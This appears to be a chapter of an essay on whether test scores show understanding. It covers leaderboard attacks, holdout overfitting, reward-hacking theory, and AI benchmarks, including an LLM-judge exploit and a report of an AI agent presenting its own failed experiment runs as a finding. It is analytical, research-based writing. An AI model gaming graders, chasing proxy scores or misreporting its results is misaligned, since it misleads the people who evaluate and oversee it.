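The calculation that 299 correct answers show an error rate below 1% assumed that what Anna had learned didn't depend on which questions the examiner drew. If there are a million possible questions and she gets the 299 beforehand, she can learn those answers, get full marks, and be unable to answer the other 99.97%.

She doesn't even need to steal the paper if she can take the same test repeatedly and see her exact score each time. Here is how she could find the answers to five yes/no questions without reading them:

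| Attempt | Answers | Score | What Anna learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 3 | Three of the answers are yes |
| 2 | no, yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | The first is yes |
| 3 | yes, no, yes, yes, yes | 4 | The second is no |
| 4 | yes, yes, no, yes, yes | 2 | The third is yes |
| 5 | yes, yes, yes, no, yes | 4 | The fourth is no, so the fifth is yes |
| 6 | yes, no, yes, no, yes | 5 | |

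With 100 questions, she needs one initial attempt and 99 more, changing a single answer in each. She will get full marks by her 101st attempt. Cleverer methods are faster, but none is guaranteed to find the key in fewer than 16 attempts, because 15 scores with 101 possible values each can't distinguish between all 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. On 100 new questions, she would still get about half right by guessing.

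People can also do this by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who wants to predict a yes/no label from 10,000 measurements. She has 10,000 records to learn from and a "holdout" of 10,000 more for testing. The measurements are random and a coin toss decides each label, so no method can really do better than 50%. The analyst picks measurements that seem to go with the label in both sets of records and combines 500 of them into a predictor. It is right more than 63% of the time on the holdout, because she also used those records to choose the measurements.

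In a machine learning competition, teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, which they can use to raise their scores without getting better at the task. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill. A team submits many sheets of random answers, keeps the ones that score at least half, and then submits the majority answer to each question. The kept sheets are, on average, right slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, a rough calculation puts the final score at about 61%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack did no better than chance on 8,000 other questions that didn't count towards the leaderboard.

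### Telling candidates less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again. Changing one answer on Anna's test moves her score by at most one point, so if the margin is five points, she learns nothing from the change. She can't learn much from larger jumps either, because only about twenty of them fit between 0 and 100.

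If n is the number of questions and k the number of attempts, an attacker can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard up in proportion to √(k/n). The error of the Ladder grows at most in proportion to

(log k / n)^(1/3).

Going from 1,000 attempts to 100,000 therefore multiplies the first error by ten (if it has room to grow that much) and the bound on the second by less than 1.2. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2) in general, up to a constant. With 100 questions and 100 attempts, the Ladder's formula gives about 0.36 before multiplying by any constant, so the guarantee is useless for a test as short as an ordinary exam. A competitor can also open several accounts, and according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the organiser needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of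 accounts.

Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, compares an analyst's result on her own data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, she learns only that they are. If they differ, she gets the holdout result with some random noise added. Almost all her checks therefore reveal next to nothing about the holdout, and she can make an enormous number of them as long as few find a discrepancy. After too many discrepancies, the method stops answering. Other researchers' results suggest that some such limit is unavoidable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions about n records if each question may depend on earlier answers.

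Leaderboards seem to suffer less in practice than we would expect from this mathematics. Blum and Hardt reran a competition on predicting the quality of photos, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the original ones, because the teams had hardly overfitted to the public questions. Blum and Hardt suggest that a team that looks only for clear improvements over its previous best behaves as if the Ladder were in place. So an optimizer can have an easy way to cheat and not take it, which is a small exception to the "will" in step 5.

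All these remedies make a score a better estimate of how the candidate would do on other questions of the same sort. They don't help if one shortcut works on all of those questions, as "because they are needy" does when an exam asks only about people in desperate need.

### When understanding is the cheapest way to score

Suppose it takes Anna an hour to learn the hot tub's map and half a minute to memorise one answer. If she knows which twenty questions are coming, she can memorise the answers in ten minutes, and learning the map would waste her time. If she doesn't know, and needs 90% to pass, she would have to memorise about 656 of the 729 answers, which would take nearly five and a half hours. The quickest way to pass is then to understand the hot tub, even if she has no interest in it.

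An examiner can therefore try to make mimicry take more effort, and economists have studied how far rewards can achieve that. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. If time spent on one task leaves less for the others, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, and a flat salary may be better. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Their argument assumes that teachers would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus.

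Kleinberg and Raghavan make no such assumption. Their student cares only about her grade and has a fixed amount of time, and the teacher sees her marks but not how she earned them. She can study, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Suppose an hour of each has these effects:

| One hour of | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 6 | 6 |
| Cheating on the test | 10 | 0 |
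| Looking up the homework | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an hour of studying raises both a student's test mark and her other mark by 6 points, while an hour of cheating raises one of them by 10 and leaves the other unchanged. If only the test counts, she cheats on it. If both marks count equally, she studies, because an hour of studying adds 6 points to her average and an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 5. The teacher can get her to study by giving the test any weight between 40 and 60%.

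Now suppose a new website lets her earn 20 homework points in an hour. She can match the marks from an hour of studying by cheating on the test for 36 minutes and looking up homework for 18, which leaves six minutes to spare. No choice of weights will then make her study, because the test would have to count for at most 60% of the grade to stop her cheating on it and at least 70% to stop her looking up the homework. In general, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a grading rule can get a student to put in the intended effort exactly when she can't improve her marks by spending the same time on other activities. They consider all rules under which better marks never lower the grade, and show that if any of these works, a weighted sum does too.

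Understanding has an advantage over shortcuts because it helps with many different tasks. Someone with Hills's six abilities can follow, explain, infer and diagnose, while a mimic needs a separate shortcut for each of these if the test covers them all. This is a good reason to mix why-questions with what-if questions, as de Regt and his colleagues propose for other reasons. The advantage disappears if one shortcut works for every question, as when a tutor supplies the answers through an earpiece.

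The theorem also assumes that the teacher knows how many points an hour of each activity earns, and that students plan perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies students, or other candidates, who only partly know how the rule works and how their marks affect one another. This makes a good rule harder to design, and designing one can be computationally difficult even with full information. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't think the teacher should rely on secrecy, because people can work out a rule by watching the decisions it produces. Nor should he want a test whose result effort can't change, since nobody would have a reason to study for it.

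### Scores that nobody can game

Ideally, a test's score couldn't rise while understanding falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) ask when this kind of guarantee is possible for AI systems that learn from rewards. The "true" reward measures what the designers want, and the "proxy" reward is what they use in training. A proxy is called unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward.

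Their main result is that this almost never happens if the system can adopt any policy (a rule for deciding what to do in each situation), including policies that choose at random. It happens only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant, which for an exam means giving everyone the same mark.

A student with three options shows why random choices matter:

| Policy | Score | Understanding |
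|---|---|---|
| Doze | 0 | 0 |
| Cram | 8 | 1 |
| Study | 10 | 10 |

With only these three policies, the score can't mislead anyone, because both columns rank them in the same order. But suppose she tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to study or doze. She then averages 5 for both score and understanding. If she switches to cramming, her score rises to 8 and her understanding drops to 1. The averages change linearly with the proportions in which she mixes her policies, so unless the two rewards agree completely, some change will raise one and lower the other.

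This supports step 5 less than it seems to. Studying still gets the highest score in the table, so a student who keeps looking for improvements will end up studying. The theorem shows that some change would raise the score and reduce understanding, but not that an optimizer will make that change or stop there. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist if there are finitely many policies, or if the system never chooses at random.

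*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what worries examiners. A proxy may correlate with the true reward while the system behaves as usual, but training the system to raise the proxy may break that correlation and leave the system worse than before. Exam marks presumably correlate with understanding among pupils who revise in the usual way, but this does not show that the correlation will hold after a tutoring company has spent a year studying the exam.

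### Fresh questions from a familiar source

Examiners can try to restore the sampling bound by writing new questions after everyone has finished preparing. A leaked exam paper or a list of past scores then doesn't help directly, but candidates can still learn the habits of whoever or whatever writes the questions.

Suppose a computer generates questions about the hot tub by changing one thing at a time. It might ask what happens if the timer fails, or if someone disconnects the heater. The observer who believes that the heater needs only the pump will get all of these questions right, because her error affects her answer only when the power is cut and someone keeps the pump running, which takes two changes. Only one of the 60 questions that change two things reveals the error. If the generator never makes two changes at once, her error will go undetected no matter how many new questions she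 answers.

Researchers do something similar with AI systems when they rewrite a benchmark's questions and compare the scores. For MATH-Perturb, published in 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known collection of competition mathematics. Some changes left the method of solution alone, and others made the usual method fail. On the problems where the usual method failed, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Some models still applied the usual method to these problems.

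One would expect that from a student who has learned types of question rather than the subject. However, the altered problems were also harder, so a student who understood everything might have done worse on them too. Both models are long out of date, and the drops don't show what current models can do. The more lasting point is that changing only the numbers in an old problem tests very little. An examiner has to change what makes the method work, and after a few changes of the same kind, candidates can prepare for them.

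### The grader as a target

Questions that ask for an explanation are harder to prepare for than yes/no questions, but somebody has to mark the answers, and the marker's preferences become a second target. A student can learn what her examiner likes to read, and an AI system can learn the same about an automatic grader.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, use such a grader for WhatIfBench, a set of 220 what-if questions on science, history and society. A typical question is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They selected the questions from 611 candidates collected from public websites such as Quora and alternative-history forums. Since no single answer is correct, they score the reasoning.

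A language model, GPT-5.4, marks every answer, first breaking it into claims and the links between them. The process score is the percentage of causal links that the answer clearly supports. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 gives between 1 and 10 points on each of several criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues tested six models, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. The table shows three of the six and an imaginary fourth candidate that answers every question with one plain sentence about a cause and its effect.

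| Candidate | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| One causal sentence | 100 | 10 | 55 |

If the grader finds a single link in that sentence and accepts it, the process score is 100. The rubric score can't fall below 10, because 1 is the lowest mark for each criterion. So an answer that meets none of the criteria would get 55, more than Qwen3-Max and slightly less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came fourth with 55.12. Nobody had trained the six models on the benchmark, so their training hadn't rewarded them for exploiting this. But a model trained to raise the final score might well learn to give short answers before it learned to give good ones.

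Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the grader's final scores and human judgements, compared with 0.94 between the human judges themselves. That is quite good, but nobody wrote the answers to get a high score from the grader. If they had, the agreement could break down in the way *Correlated Proxies* describes. Wang and colleagues also say that the process score measures whether an answer supports its own links, not whether those links are true, so the shaman in the café would do well on it. GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as the model that marked it, so it would be worth checking the ranking with a different judge.

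The kinds of mistakes are better evidence of understanding than the total scores. Among answers with a final score below 60, the most common failing for every model was a gap in the causal chain, which appeared in about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Between 14% and 39% of weak answers, depending on the model, drifted away from the premise. Grimm's examiner would look for these faults. But the benchmark has no scores for human candidates, and few people could trace the effects of a world without smartphones and leave no gaps.

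### Equal scores, unequal work

Some evidence that targeted scores mislead comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied at the top of this index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, marked by hand to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

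If two candidates have the same score on one set of tests and very different scores on another, the first set can't measure everything that matters for the second. Training for benchmarks may partly explain the difference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some models to a high school student coached for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It also describes what looks very much like a failure of understanding. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited the length of their replies so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who understood the experiment would have asked what would happen with a higher limit.

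Some of the gap must come from something other than understanding, though. Epoch's tasks included designing graphics, and in the earlier round Anthropic's Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart. A person can understand data well and still draw ugly charts. An index also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index at the time, although it was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Two models can also tie on an index when one is better at mathematics and the other at programming, even if neither has faked anything.

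The choice of tasks also matters. The first round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. So the 17 points are good evidence that the index leaves something out, but not that one model understands more than the other. Some of the trouble may come from badly made tests. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently reached a verdict on four benchmarks and judged three of them to be flawed.

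### Problems without an answer key

Mathematics is a harder case for the pessimist about tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. If step 5 held for this test, we would expect the model to have found some way to score well without being able to do much new mathematics. But the announcement also reports that the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems.

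An open problem is a completely fresh question, because nobody has an answer to leak. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long known a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table. Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, even though the two formulas look alike.

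The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the proofs. Anthropic's shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about

e^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps for an n × n table, where c is some positive constant. That eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both come with a version that a computer can check line by line in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

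Lean is also a much stricter grader than GPT-5.4. It rejects a proof that has even one invalid step, however persuasive the proof sounds. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. An optimizer that tries to pass Lean's check can still save effort in many ways, but it has to produce a correct proof.

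A mimic could not have produced these proofs from memory alone, because there was no proof to remember. A computer could not have found them by trying every possible text either, because there are too many, which is also why Block's table doesn't fit in the universe. According to Aaronson, both proofs take a difficult new step that compresses the calculation, then finish with diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods in the field. Using an old method in a new place is close to the reasoning about similar cases that Hills requires. We mostly hear about the problems AI systems solve, not the ones they fail on, so we can't judge their reliability from a few proofs. But the proofs do show that a system trained to score well in mathematics can learn more than tricks that work only on tests.

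The ability doesn't seem to carry over to everything else. Aaronson also reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster way to connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight, a problem specialists had worked on for decades. The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Anyone who asks whether it understands has to say what, as we would with a brilliant mathematician who can't run an office.

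A correct proof also doesn't show that its author can explain it. Anthropic's models also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean version at 17.4 million lines. In October OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to certain hard problems. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI system's help. It referred to earlier work without saying why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant.

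De Regt's examiner would mark the paper down severely. But Moshkovitz also asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from across the paper. Lean had certified the proof without requiring any such explanation, so a system trained only to produce proofs that Lean accepts would not have been rewarded for learning to give one.
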